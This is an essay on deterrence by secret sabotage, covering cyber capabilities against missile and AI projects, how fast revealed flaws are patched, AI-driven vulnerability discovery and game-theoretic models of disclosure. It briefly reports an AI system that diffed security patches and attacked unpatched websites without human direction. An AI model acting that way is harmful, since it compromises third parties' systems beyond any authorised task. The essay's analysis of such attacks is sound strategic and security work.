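# Deterring with Sabotage Capabilities That Must Stay Secret to Work

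## Why a threat must be known and some weapons must stay hidden

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. A threat can deter an actor only if the actor knows about it and believes it. But many ways to sabotage another state's work depend on that state not knowing about them. A software flaw or a defect in an imported part, for example, is useful only until the owner finds and fixes it. This makes it hard for a state to threaten to use such a capability and also keep it secret.

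North Korea's missiles show the difficulty. President Obama ordered a secret sabotage programme around 2014, and soon afterwards the missiles began to explode, veer off course or crash into the sea, according to *US waging secret effort against North Korea missile program*, a Fox News summary of a New York Times investigation. Analysts disagree about how much of this the Americans caused. But even if the programme worked as well as its supporters believe, American officials could have used it as a threat only by telling Pyongyang that its missiles were going to fail. North Korean engineers would then have had good reason to take the missiles apart and inspect them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) concludes that once the North Koreans understood the weaknesses, they could repair them, and the American technique would lose most or all of its value.

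Suspicion alone may be enough to make a state search for sabotage. NK News' *Kim Jong Un to investigate espionage linked to failed missile launch* (2016) reported that Kim planned an inquiry into whether American and South Korean spies were behind a run of failed launches, and that it would examine imported computer chips, among other things. The story relies on a single defector-led group quoting an unnamed source, so it is thin evidence, though the reaction is plausible.

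The same problem now applies to artificial intelligence. Some strategists fear that the first state to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate the others. Under a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter rivals from trying to do this by threatening to sabotage their projects. Cyberattacks are one proposed method, so part of the threat would depend on weaknesses that a rival could fix if it knew about them.

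### What a deterrent threat needs

The standard vocabulary comes from the American scholar Glenn Snyder, who in 1960 described deterrence as the power to dissuade another party from acting against one's interests. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, a survey for the Australian navy's research centre, credits Snyder with dividing deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by punishment persuades the target that even a successful attempt would bring it more harm than gain, while deterrence by denial persuades it that the attempt would fail. Snyder's example of denial was an army strong enough to stop an enemy from taking territory.

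Writing in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Schaub (2009) put both kinds into one comparison. The target weighs what it expects from defiance against what it expects from compliance; a denial threat lowers the expected benefits of defiance and a punishment threat raises its costs. In symbols, let p be the chance of success the target expects, B the gain from success, C the costs it expects to bear, and S the value it puts on holding off. The target goes ahead when

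pB − C > S.

Denial works mainly by lowering p, the chance of success, and punishment by raising C, the cost. Every term is the target's own estimate, so a capability hidden from the target does not deter it. In an example with invented figures, a government values success at 100, expects costs of 20, values holding off at 10, and estimates a 60 percent chance of success. Going ahead is worth 40 to it, so it goes ahead. If a rival secretly acquires a means of sabotage that cuts the real chance to 20 percent, going ahead is worth nothing, and a government that knew this would hold off. A government that does not know still estimates 60 percent, starts the project, and probably fails. The sabotage may stop the project, but it did not deter the government from starting it.

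Military doctrine reaches the same point. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 1/19* (2019), a doctrine note for the armed forces, lists capability, credibility (which includes the will to carry out the threat) and communication as conditions for deterrence, all resting on an understanding of the adversary. It defines even capability by what the adversary perceives. In a 1960 book, Henry Kissinger described deterrence as the product of capability, will and the aggressor's belief in both. *The Cyber Deterrence Dilemma* (Kravetz, 2025) explains that he multiplied the three factors because deterrence fails if any one of them is zero. Nobody can put real numbers into this formula, and the ministry concedes that deterrence has so far escaped quantitative measurement, but the formula helps show how a secret weapon differs from an ordinary one. A state can strengthen belief in an ordinary weapon through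 a parade, a test or an exercise without reducing its capability. When a weapon depends on the target's ignorance, the evidence that raises belief also lowers capability, so revealing it may weaken deterrence overall.

A threat to sabotage a project is a threat of denial, since it is meant to convince the target that the project will not work, but its holder cannot demonstrate the capability in an exercise without showing the target where to look. Strategists tend to prefer denial to punishment partly because denial is easier to communicate. Rushby cites Zilincik and Sweij, who note that a state can show its means of denial in exercises more easily than it can convey a willingness to punish after the fact. That holds for ships and air defences, but not for sabotage. Secrecy is less of a problem for punishment, because a government can promise "severe consequences" without saying which of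 its many instruments it would use, and most of those instruments would still work if the target knew about them.

### Weapons that depend on ignorance

Green and Long illustrate the political half of the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador discloses the machine's existence only after a rogue American general has launched one. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that the whole purpose of such a device "is lost … if you keep it a secret". Although the machine guaranteed retaliation, it could not deter the general because he did not know it existed.

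The film's case is technically easy, though, because the machine would have worked just as well after a public announcement. The Soviets lost their deterrent for no military reason. Green and Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, military means whose effect depends on the adversary not knowing about them. Nearly every weapon gains something from surprise, but a new tank still drives and fires after the enemy has read about it. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast episode, Long explained that a clandestine capability relies on a vulnerability in the adversary, so it can lose all its usefulness once the adversary finds and fixes that vulnerability.

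Capabilities other than hacking can also depend on secrecy. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter submarines or find another countermeasure. A spy ring in the US Navy revealed the secret. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles, which let them keep their submarines in protected waters close to home, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the advantage they had lost.

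The holder of a secret sabotage capability has three obvious options, and Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find a fault in each. It can stay silent, but a threat the adversary doesn't know about can't deter. It can claim to have the capability without offering proof, but the adversary is likely to dismiss the claim, since a bluffer would make the same one. Or it can demonstrate the capability, but this may give the adversary what it needs to build a countermeasure, which would eliminate both the weapon and the threat. These outcomes are not certain, and the loss is sometimes acceptable. Green and Long argue that a long peacetime rivalry can make disclosure worthwhile.

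In the podcast, Long raised another problem with keeping capabilities secret. If both sides hide their best capabilities, each will count its own hidden capabilities but not the other's when judging its chances in a war. Both may then be overconfident and more willing to fight.

Nuclear weapons avoid most of this problem because no state has a defence that could reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Knowing that the missiles exist, how far they fly and roughly how many there are does not help the target much. Britain could therefore be open during the Cold War, and the Ministry of Defence describes repeated demonstrations of capability to the Soviets, backed by large exercises. Nuclear forces do have secrets, most obviously the position of a submarine at sea, but a government can advertise the submarine and hide its position because the threat does not depend on the target knowing where it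 is. Booth and Reddie (2026) argue in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that a missile test strengthens a threat, whereas a public demonstration of a cyber capability can weaken it by prompting the other side to patch and adapt.

Secrecy is probably not the only reason cyber threats deter less than nuclear ones. Booth and Reddie ran a wargame, Tantalus, in which players chose an action, received any threats from other players, and could then revise their choice if a threat was relevant to it. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats of cyber punishment made players change course less often than nuclear threats did. The researchers conclude that players did not doubt the threatener's capability but saw the two kinds of threat differently. They acknowledge that a game cannot show how a cabinet would behave. Still, even if a state found a way to prove its capability, its rival might believe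 the threat and go ahead anyway.

James Holmes of the US Naval War College objected that Green and Long had drawn the choice too sharply. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, separates a capability, which is the ability to do something, from the equipment that does it. A navy can reveal that it is able to hit ships at a certain distance but keep the missile's technical data secret, gaining both the political and the military benefit. This works for a missile, because an enemy who learns only its range can do little to stop it. It works less well for sabotage, because a rival who learns that someone can make its rockets fail knows which systems to inspect, even if it doesn't know what to look for. How much protection remains depends on how hard the flaw is to find, which varies widely. In Axios' *Experts say the U.S. could have cyber sabotaged North Korea's missile*, a former official of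 the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, said that if the United States had planted malicious software in many missile components, North Korea would struggle to find all of it.

### The parts of a cyber capability

Breaking a cyber capability into its parts makes it clearer what exactly the rival has to find. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* divides a successful attack into a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, and compares these to the burglary of a file cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way of getting to the cabinet, which is simple if the cabinet is in an office in Washington and very hard if it is aboard the International Space Station. The payload is what the intruder does after opening the drawer, such as destroying or altering the papers.

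An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of one particular weakness. A zero-day is a weakness that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not repaired; the name refers to the zero days the defender has had to deal with it. Attackers who find such flaws keep them secret, and the National Academies committee observed that some cyber weapons work only once or a few times.

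Access to a target is a separate asset from the exploit, and often takes more work to acquire. Anyone can reach a public website, but the electronics on board a fighter aircraft have no connection to the internet, so an attacker would need an agent, a supplier or some other way of getting physically close to them. 38 North (2017), a publication devoted to North Korea, described a ballistic missile as almost completely cut off from the outside world, connected only by a wire to its launch control. If that is right, the Americans may never have had a way in. An attacker can also lose access while keeping the exploit, for example when the target replaces a machine or moves the work to another network. Conversely, the target can patch the original flaw without removing an intruder who entered earlier.

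Spying and sabotage need the same kinds of vulnerability and access, and technically they differ only in the payload. A government that discovers a foreign foothold in its systems may therefore be unable to tell whether it is meant for spying or for an attack, so a foothold alone is an unclear threat.

### Deterring, delaying and stopping

A state might use sabotage to deter, delay or stop a project, and discussions of sabotage often confuse these aims. Deterring a project means getting its owner to decide against it. Delaying it means making it finish later while the owner keeps trying. Stopping it means damaging it so badly that the owner cannot complete it. Only deterrence depends on what the owner expects. A state can delay or stop a project without sending any message, because the sabotage acts directly on the machines, the parts and the people's time.

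Secrecy is an advantage for these two purposes. The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) describes the best-known case, Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet took control of the centrifuges and made them destroy themselves without the operators' knowledge. If the operators had known, they could have shut the machines down.

In the North Korean case, too, advocates credit sabotage with delay. According to Times reporting quoted by OODA Loop, they say it put off by several years the day when the North could threaten American cities with nuclear missiles, while other experts blame the failures on manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence. Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken* reports that 88 percent of the launches of the North's most threatening missiles had ended in self-destruction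 since the sabotage programme sped up, but even officials inside the agencies that ran it found it nearly impossible to say whether any single failure was caused by sabotage or by something like bad welding or bad luck.

That confusion helps a saboteur who wants delay, because engineers who blame their own welding will spend months on it, but it does not help deter their government, which learns nothing about what a foreign power can do. Repeated failure might discourage a government even if it never learned the cause, by lowering its estimate of p in the comparison above, though that would be denial without a threat. North Korea, however, kept testing and launched its first intercontinental ballistic missile in July 2017.

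## How fast a cyber capability loses its effect once revealed

How a target responds to a disclosure depends on how much it has learned. If North Korea's engineers had known only that somebody could make their missiles fail, they would have had to inspect everything. If they had known that the fault lay in imported computer chips, they could have inspected only those. If they had also known the method, they could have tested each chip for it and started on a repair.

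*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists the steps a target must take to defend itself after an attack. It must detect the attack, find the vulnerability, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then write and install a patch. Until the target finishes, the attacker can use the weapon again, sometimes against the same victim. A government that announces its capability spares the target the need to detect an attack, and if it offers proof, it may also spare the target the search for the vulnerability.

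A capability's residual effectiveness, r, is the share of its chance of success that remains after the target has learned of it and responded. If a means of sabotage has a 60% chance of working while it is secret and a 15% chance after the target has responded, r is 15/60, or 0.25. An r of 0 means that the target has completely fixed the vulnerability, while a nuclear missile has an r close to 1. Because the target needs time to respond, r depends on when it is measured. The same capability might have an r of 0.9 the day after disclosure and 0.1 six months later.

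Writing a patch usually takes weeks. Healey's *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* (Lawfare, 2023) reports that developers needed about two weeks to fix Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an average of about two weeks for serious flaws that the company's AI model found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

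Installing the patch takes longer. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises Verizon's latest yearly study of data breaches, which found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. Verizon looked at flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, which ought to be the most urgent, and found that the 13,000 organisations in the study had completely fixed only 26 percent of them. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws.

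*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) tracks the same kind of flaw week by week, using data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government list, 35 percent of the affected installations were still unrepaired, and about 9 percent had no near-term prospect of repair. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was only 9 days. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because Qualys counts each copy of a flaw separately, whereas Verizon counts the time until an organisation has dealt with all of them. Qualys sells patching tools, so its counts deserve more trust than its conclusion that organisations need to automate.

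These surveys leave out the fastest response. A defender who knows which machine is at risk can disconnect it or switch off the vulnerable function before anyone has written a patch. This may take only hours, and it closes the attacker's route, though it disrupts the defender's own work.

### Footholds, passwords, designs and skills

How long a capability lasts depends on the type of flaw, the access, the payload, and the skill of the attacker and the defender. For example, an attacker can keep access to a system after the exploit used to gain it stops working.

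*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. One piece of hidden software, BRICKSTORM, stayed on network equipment for nearly 400 days. It survived restarts and ordinary clean-up, and the equipment could not run the usual security software, so investigators had little to examine. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in was gone. Mandiant can count only the intrusions that someone found, so its figures probably leave out the longest-lived ones.

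Intruders can keep their access for months after they are detected. Healey gives an average of 75 days to contain a breach after detecting it. In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had entered many American organisations in a campaign that included the software company SolarWinds. Three months later the government would say only that it had "largely" removed them from its systems. An intruder who has spread across many networks is hard to remove, but access through a single identified machine may last only until the defender replaces it.

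Stolen passwords and digital keys vary even more in how long they stay useful. An owner who knows which one was stolen can cancel it in minutes, but otherwise it may keep working for years. Kutscher describes attackers taking long-lived keys from software suppliers and using them to enter the suppliers' customers. Owners can be slow to fix even the weaknesses they know about. Verizon found that outside suppliers took close to eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and faulty permissions.

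A weakness in a machine's design lasts until the owner replaces or rebuilds the machine. The same is true of a flaw in a product whose maker no longer issues updates. Ablon and Bogart (2017) call such flaws "immortal" in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study. The owner may know all about such a weakness and still be exposed to it. Capabilities that exploit these weaknesses keep the highest r after disclosure, provided the owner cannot take the machine out of service.

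Disclosure does least damage to the skill of the people who found the flaw. Ablon and Bogart's researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once they had found an exploitable flaw, and they finished 71 percent of exploits within a month. A state that has such people can reveal one exploit and start on another, but not every state has them. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview with a researcher at ETH Zurich, discusses why states struggle to build a military cyber force and notes that past operations were often messier and less successful than press coverage suggested. A state with few skilled people has more to lose from revealing a capability because replacing it will take longer.

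### How long a flaw stays secret if its holder says nothing

A secret capability can lose value even if its holder never reveals it, because someone else may find the same flaw. In the best-known public measurement of this loss, Ablon and Bogart obtained 207 exploits that a private group of researchers had built between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group discovered it. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no trait that predicted how long a flaw would stay secret, though the sample may have been too small to show one. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average.

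The study also estimated how often outsiders find a flaw that somebody is keeping secret. Outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the stock of secret flaws in a typical year and less than 1 percent in a typical 90-day period. The annual figure is more optimistic than the average life of 6.9 years, which implies losing about 13 percent of the stock each year. Ablon and Bogart report that the rate varied greatly with the interval they chose, reaching 40 percent over the full 14 years.

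Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out two limits of the study. Its exploits came from one group, which may not be typical. It also measured how often flaws became public, whereas a government hoarding them mostly wants to know how often a rival finds them in secret. A rival's agency might search in quite different places, which would make the overlap between their finds lower than the study's figure. The study does not cover theft, which had already exposed American hacking tools by the time it was published.

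Even with these limits, the difference between secret and revealed flaws is large. In the period RAND studied, a holder who kept its flaws secret for three months would typically have lost fewer than one in a hundred. After a flaw appears on the government's list, organisations fix about two thirds of the affected installations within four weeks.

### Whether a revealed capability is finished

Many scholars argue that a government gains nothing by brandishing a cyber capability (deliberately letting a rival see that it holds one), because the display can leave the capability "rendered inert". Martin Libicki, an early writer on cyber conflict, was more cautious in 2013, when he expected a specific display to make the target try harder to find the flaw or work around it.

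Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts that a target can patch a flaw once it knows about it, but he thinks patching can be slow enough for a revealed capability to stay useful for coercion long after disclosure. Nearly a year after the discovery of the Log4Shell flaw, about a quarter or more of downloads of the affected software were still vulnerable versions, and a US review board expected the flaw to remain in some systems for a decade or more. EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft software, powered two worldwide outbreaks of malicious software, and two years later more than a million machines were still open to it. Healey also cites a RAND analysis of 5.2 million attempted attacks, in which 66 percent of the exploits used flaws at least five years old.

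Research by Kenna Security, which Healey draws on, found a more complicated decline. Attackers have the advantage until a patch exists. Defenders gain it a week or two after the patch and hold it for six or seven months, while they fix systems faster than attackers try to break into them. After that, the organisations that still have not patched mostly do nothing, and attackers regain the advantage over them.

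This evidence is good, but it concerns large populations of computers. The RAND figures count attempts, many of them probably automatic, so they show that attackers still hope to find neglected machines but not how often they succeed. If 9 percent of machines stay open indefinitely, as in the Qualys data, and each one's state is independent of the others, an attacker who needs any one of 50 machines has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one open. An attacker who needs one particular machine has only a 9 percent chance, and less if its owner has received a warning. So r could stay near 1 for years for a threat to disrupt some hospitals or power companies somewhere in a country, but fall close to 0 within weeks for a threat to stop one laboratory.

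Healey concedes that the standard view fits best when the display concerns a narrow target, such as one government department or company, and that the best-funded defenders should be able to patch or evict quickly. But he replies that "quickly" may still mean days or weeks. When Russian intruders got into the State Department's systems in 2014, expelling them was a prolonged fight. If a military crisis lasts two weeks, a capability only needs to survive that long.

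That reply works for a crisis but not for a long project. To discourage a rival from a programme lasting several years, a government needs its threat to remain believable throughout, and the rival has all that time to look for the weakness. The rival could also delay the programme until it has finished the search.

Secrecy also matters most against careful defenders. Ablon and Bogart observe that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep up with their patches, because known flaws are enough to get into the others. So a government can threaten a careless target by referring openly to known flaws, but it needs a secret to threaten a careful target, which is also the most likely to act on a warning. We can therefore infer little from Healey's old vulnerabilities about the capabilities that governments are most anxious to hide. How well AI developers defend themselves is a separate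 matter, but a project that a government considers vital to national security would have the money and the motive to be careful.

### What AI changed in 2025 and 2026

Artificial intelligence had little measurable effect on any of this in 2025. Verizon's latest study covers breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, and Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Attackers were already getting faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 they took an average of 63 days to start exploiting a flaw. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning exploitation typically began a week before a patch existed.

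In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release, so that they could look for flaws in important software. A month later it reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic also says the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

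*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Old flaws may have stayed secret for long periods partly because few people had time to search thoroughly, and the cost of searching has now fallen.

Repair has not kept up with discovery. In open-source software, Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws it rated serious. Human reviewers examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 62 percent as real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic expects many more patches, since it was still early in the 90 days it allows for a fix.

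Anthropic was reporting on its own product. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, says something in the data is "fishy", and complains that the company will not release details. He agrees that Mythos is finding many flaws and that almost none have patches. Which model is best matters less here, because similar ability in several models would speed up discovery even more.

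Companies fix their own code faster than volunteers fix open-source software. Anthropic says that customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were faster because they did not have to wait for volunteers. A single well-funded project is more like these companies than like the volunteers. It can scan the code it runs and often install its own fix the same day. But it also depends on open-source software and commercial products, whose makers decide when to release fixes.

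Unrevealed flaws no longer last as long for the holder of a secret capability. RAND's low rate of rediscovery came from a period when researchers searched in different ways and found different flaws. If many people now direct similar models at the same code, they will probably find more of the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security research company, counted 18 of Anthropic's findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. AI Central's newsletter *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) describes two teams that used AI models from different companies and independently discovered the same pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP within days. The code had contained them for more than a decade. These are isolated cases, and nobody has yet repeated RAND's measurement for the period since people began searching with AI.

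RAND's data roughly fit the assumption that each flaw faces a constant risk of discovery. Under that assumption, if flaws stay secret for L years on average, the chance that a flaw in a stock is still secret after t years is e^(−t/L). The first row below uses RAND's average for L, and the other two use invented figures.

| Average life of a secret flaw | Still secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
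|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 87% | 65% | 48% |
| 2 years | 61% | 22% | 8% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

If flaws lasted six months on average, a government could not save one for a crisis that might come in three years. It would have to keep finding new ones.

Second, finding new flaws has become cheaper. According to AI Central, a security start-up spent about 1,000 dollars on computing to find 21 unknown flaws in a video program that people had been examining for two decades, and attackers can now produce working exploits in hours. If a government finds g flaws a year and each lasts an average of L years, its stock settles at g × L. At RAND's average life, keeping 20 flaws in stock takes about three discoveries a year. With a life of six months, it takes 40. If AI made discovery ten times faster and lifetimes ten times shorter, the stock would stay the same size, but the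 government would have to replace flaws ten times as often. It would then lose less by revealing any one flaw, since that flaw would soon have become useless anyway and a replacement would be quicker to find.

How long this can continue depends on how many flaws there are. Ablon and Bogart gave two possible explanations for their low rate of rediscovery. Flaws might be so plentiful that two searchers rarely found the same one, or so hard to find that few searchers succeeded. The discoveries of 2026 suggest that flaws were plentiful, at least in widely used software. In that case, a target that patches one flaw still has many others, and the attacker's capability can recover. But if defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add them, the supply will shrink, g will fall and replacement will become harder. Anthropic expects that models like Mythos will eventually let developers catch most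 errors before release, but that the period before then will be dangerous.

Patches now put everyone who is slow to install them at risk. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes an AI system that Google discovered in late 2026. The system compared software before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and attacked websites still running the old version, all without human direction. A government that reveals a flaw to one rival may therefore reveal it to everyone as soon as the software maker publishes a patch, and its own citizens may run the same software.

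AI may affect some kinds of access less than others. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed dozens of arguments and concluded that AI would strengthen some parts of offence and defence and leave others unchanged, though he calls the assessments preliminary. Anthropic's counts cover flaws in code, but a project that scans its code every week still has passwords, suppliers, employees and old network equipment, and a rival may already have a way in through one of them.

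## When showing a secret capability is worth the loss

A government that reveals a means of sabotage to deter a rival makes that sabotage less effective. Whether revealing it is worthwhile depends on how effective it remains and how badly the rival wants its project. A small model with invented numbers makes this tradeoff exact, but it does not estimate any real case.

One state, the target, is deciding whether to start a project. It gains V if the project succeeds and pays C to try. Another state, the deterrer, can sabotage the project, and the target believes that the sabotage would work with probability s. To keep things simple, the project always succeeds unless sabotage stops it, and the target gains nothing by holding off. The target goes ahead if

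(1 − s)V > C.

This is the earlier comparison, pB − C > S, with the chance of success, p, equal to 1 − s and the value of holding off, S, equal to zero. Solving for s shows that the target gives up once it believes sabotage has at least a 1 − C/V chance of succeeding.

Suppose the project is worth V = 100 to the target if it succeeds and costs C = 30. The target then gives up if it thinks sabotage has at least a 70 percent chance of working. The deterrer's secret capability has an 80 percent chance of working, but the target guesses 30 percent. It therefore expects to gain 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40 and starts the project. If it had known the real chance, it would have expected to lose 10 and would not have started.

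The deterrer could tell the target the truth, but the target would then look for the weakness and try to repair it. The sabotage would then succeed with probability 0.8r, where r is the share of the capability's effectiveness that survives the repair. The target stays out only if 0.8r is at least 0.7, so the capability must keep at least 87.5% of its effectiveness. A flaw that the target can patch in a few weeks will not meet that standard for long, but a weakness built into a machine that the target cannot replace might.

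The repairs may also be expensive. Suppose the target can cut the saboteur's chance of success in half, to 40 percent. If the repairs cost nothing, the target expects a net gain of 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 and goes ahead. If they cost 30 or more, the project is no longer worth pursuing, even though r is only 0.5.

### What a failed disclosure costs

Suppose the deterrer loses 100 if the project succeeds and 10 whenever it attacks, to cover the expense and the risk of retaliation. If it hides the capability, the target goes ahead, the deterrer attacks, and the attack fails one time in five, so the deterrer's expected loss is 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 30. If it reveals the capability, it loses nothing if the target stays out, but its expected loss is 0.6 × 100 + 10 = 70 if the target repairs its systems until r is 0.5 and goes ahead anyway.

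The deterrer must choose before it knows how good the target's repairs will be. If q is the chance that disclosure deters, then disclosure costs 70 × (1 − q) on average. This is less than 30 only if q is greater than 4/7, or about 57 percent. The required chance depends on how much of the capability would survive a disclosure that failed to deter:

| r after a failed disclosure | Chance that sabotage still works | Deterrer's expected loss | Chance of deterring that makes disclosure worthwhile |
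|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | 46 | above 35% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 70 | above 57% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 90 | above 67% |
| 0 | 0% | 100 | above 70% |

In the last row the deterrer has nothing left to attack with, so it saves the 10.

A more effective capability is not always more worth showing. If the sabotage had a 95 percent chance of working, it would deter with an r of only 0.74, because it could lose more of its effect and still deter. But the deterrer would lose only 15 by hiding it, compared with 62.5 if disclosure at r = 0.5 failed to deter, so disclosure would need a 76 percent chance of deterring to be worthwhile.

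The value of the project matters even more. The next table keeps the target's cost at 30 and the true chance of sabotage at 80 percent:

| Value of success to the target (V) | Chance of sabotage that would make it give up | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.875 |
| 150 | 80% | 1 |
| 300 | 90% | impossible |
| 1,000 | 97% | impossible |

A target that values the project at 1,000 expects to gain 0.2 × 1,000 − 30 = 170 even if it knows about the capability and cannot repair the weakness. Disclosure would then destroy the capability without deterring the target, so the deterrer would do better to hide it and use it. To deter this target, it would have to threaten further punishment that raised the cost of trying from 30 to 200. A government that thinks a project will decide its country's future is probably in one of the bottom rows.

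Timing also matters. If the target has already spent 20 of its 30, only the remaining 10 counts in its decision, and it gives up only if sabotage has at least a 90 percent chance of success. A capability with an 80 percent chance would have deterred it at the start but cannot now. This favours early disclosure, but disclosing early also gives the target the most time for repairs, and a target that stays out today may come back when it has finished them. The deterrer has then swapped an expected loss of 30 now for one of 70 later, and has gained only if the delay is worth at least 40 to it.

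### Why the two sides cannot simply share the truth

Secrecy leaves both sides worse off in this example. The deterrer loses 30 on average, and the target, which expected to gain 40, loses 10. If the target had known enough to stay out, neither would have lost anything. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* addresses the general puzzle. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should usually be a bargain both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that one reason they miss it is that each has private information about its own strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Holmes notes that Green and Long pay particular attention to this article.

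The deterrer cannot just announce its capability, because it has an incentive to misrepresent what it has. Suppose the target thinks there is a 37.5 percent chance that the deterrer has the capability and a 62.5 percent chance that it has nothing. This is one way to arrive at the target's guess of 30 percent, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. A deterrer with nothing would make the same announcement, so the target's guess would stay at 30 percent.

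Evidence of the capability would help convince the target that it exists, but would also help the target make repairs that weaken it. If π is how sure the target is that the capability exists, and r is the share of its effect that remains after repairs, the target puts the chance of successful sabotage at 0.8 × π × r. It gives up only if π × r is at least 0.875. Evidence that made the target 95 percent sure and left the capability with 90 percent of its effect would fall slightly short, at 0.855. The deterrer therefore has to convince the target almost completely while revealing almost nothing that helps with repairs.

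Branislav Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) adds a reason for strong states to stay quiet even if they could prove their strength. In most models of a crisis, strong states try to look strong and weak ones imitate them. Slantchev argues that a strong state may instead pretend to be weak so that its opponent will be badly prepared if they fight. A saboteur's main worry is that a target that expects an attack will repair the vulnerability the sabotage depends on. If strong and weak states both keep quiet, a target cannot conclude from silence that its rival is weak. The strong states that could correct a target's underestimate also have the most to lose by doing so.

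Strategists had long disagreed about whether to reveal secret capabilities. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen et al., 2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two early positions. RAND researchers proposed in 1987 that the United States reveal secret capabilities to exploit the Soviet fear of American technology. The political scientist Robert Axelrod saw little value in revealing new technology in peacetime, because it would be most useful as a surprise in war.

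### Green and Long's theory

Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to signal a secret capability if others could duplicate it and the adversary may be unable to counter it. A state should therefore hide a capability that nobody else has and that the adversary could easily counter, but it can reveal one that is common and hard to counter.

The variable r measures the adversary's ability to respond, while the capability's uniqueness determines what the deterrer has left if disclosure fails. If the deterrer has a substitute with a 60 percent chance of working, it loses 50 instead of 70 when disclosure fails, and the chance of deterring needed to make disclosure worthwhile falls from 57 percent to 40 percent.

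Green and Long also think earlier scholars were too quick to conclude that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Those scholars looked mainly at crises and wars, in which losing a military advantage does immediate harm. In a long peacetime rivalry, a government also wants to impress its allies, its own public and uncommitted countries, so disclosure may benefit it even if the adversary is unmoved. If this benefit were worth 20 to the deterrer in the model, disclosure would be worthwhile with only a 2 in 7 chance of deterring the adversary.

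The Cold War cases Green and Long describe mostly fit the theory, though some of the evidence is thin. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Green and Long say the Americans did not signal it because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The theory recommends the same for a unique capability with a low r. But because the account comes from the intelligence service of a Soviet ally, Moscow may well have found out anyway, and Green and Long think it may have made the repairs in the mid-1980s. In the model, the loss from hiding is only 30 because the secret holds. If a spy is likely to reveal the secret to the target, the deterrer risks losing the capability without having used it as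 a threat.

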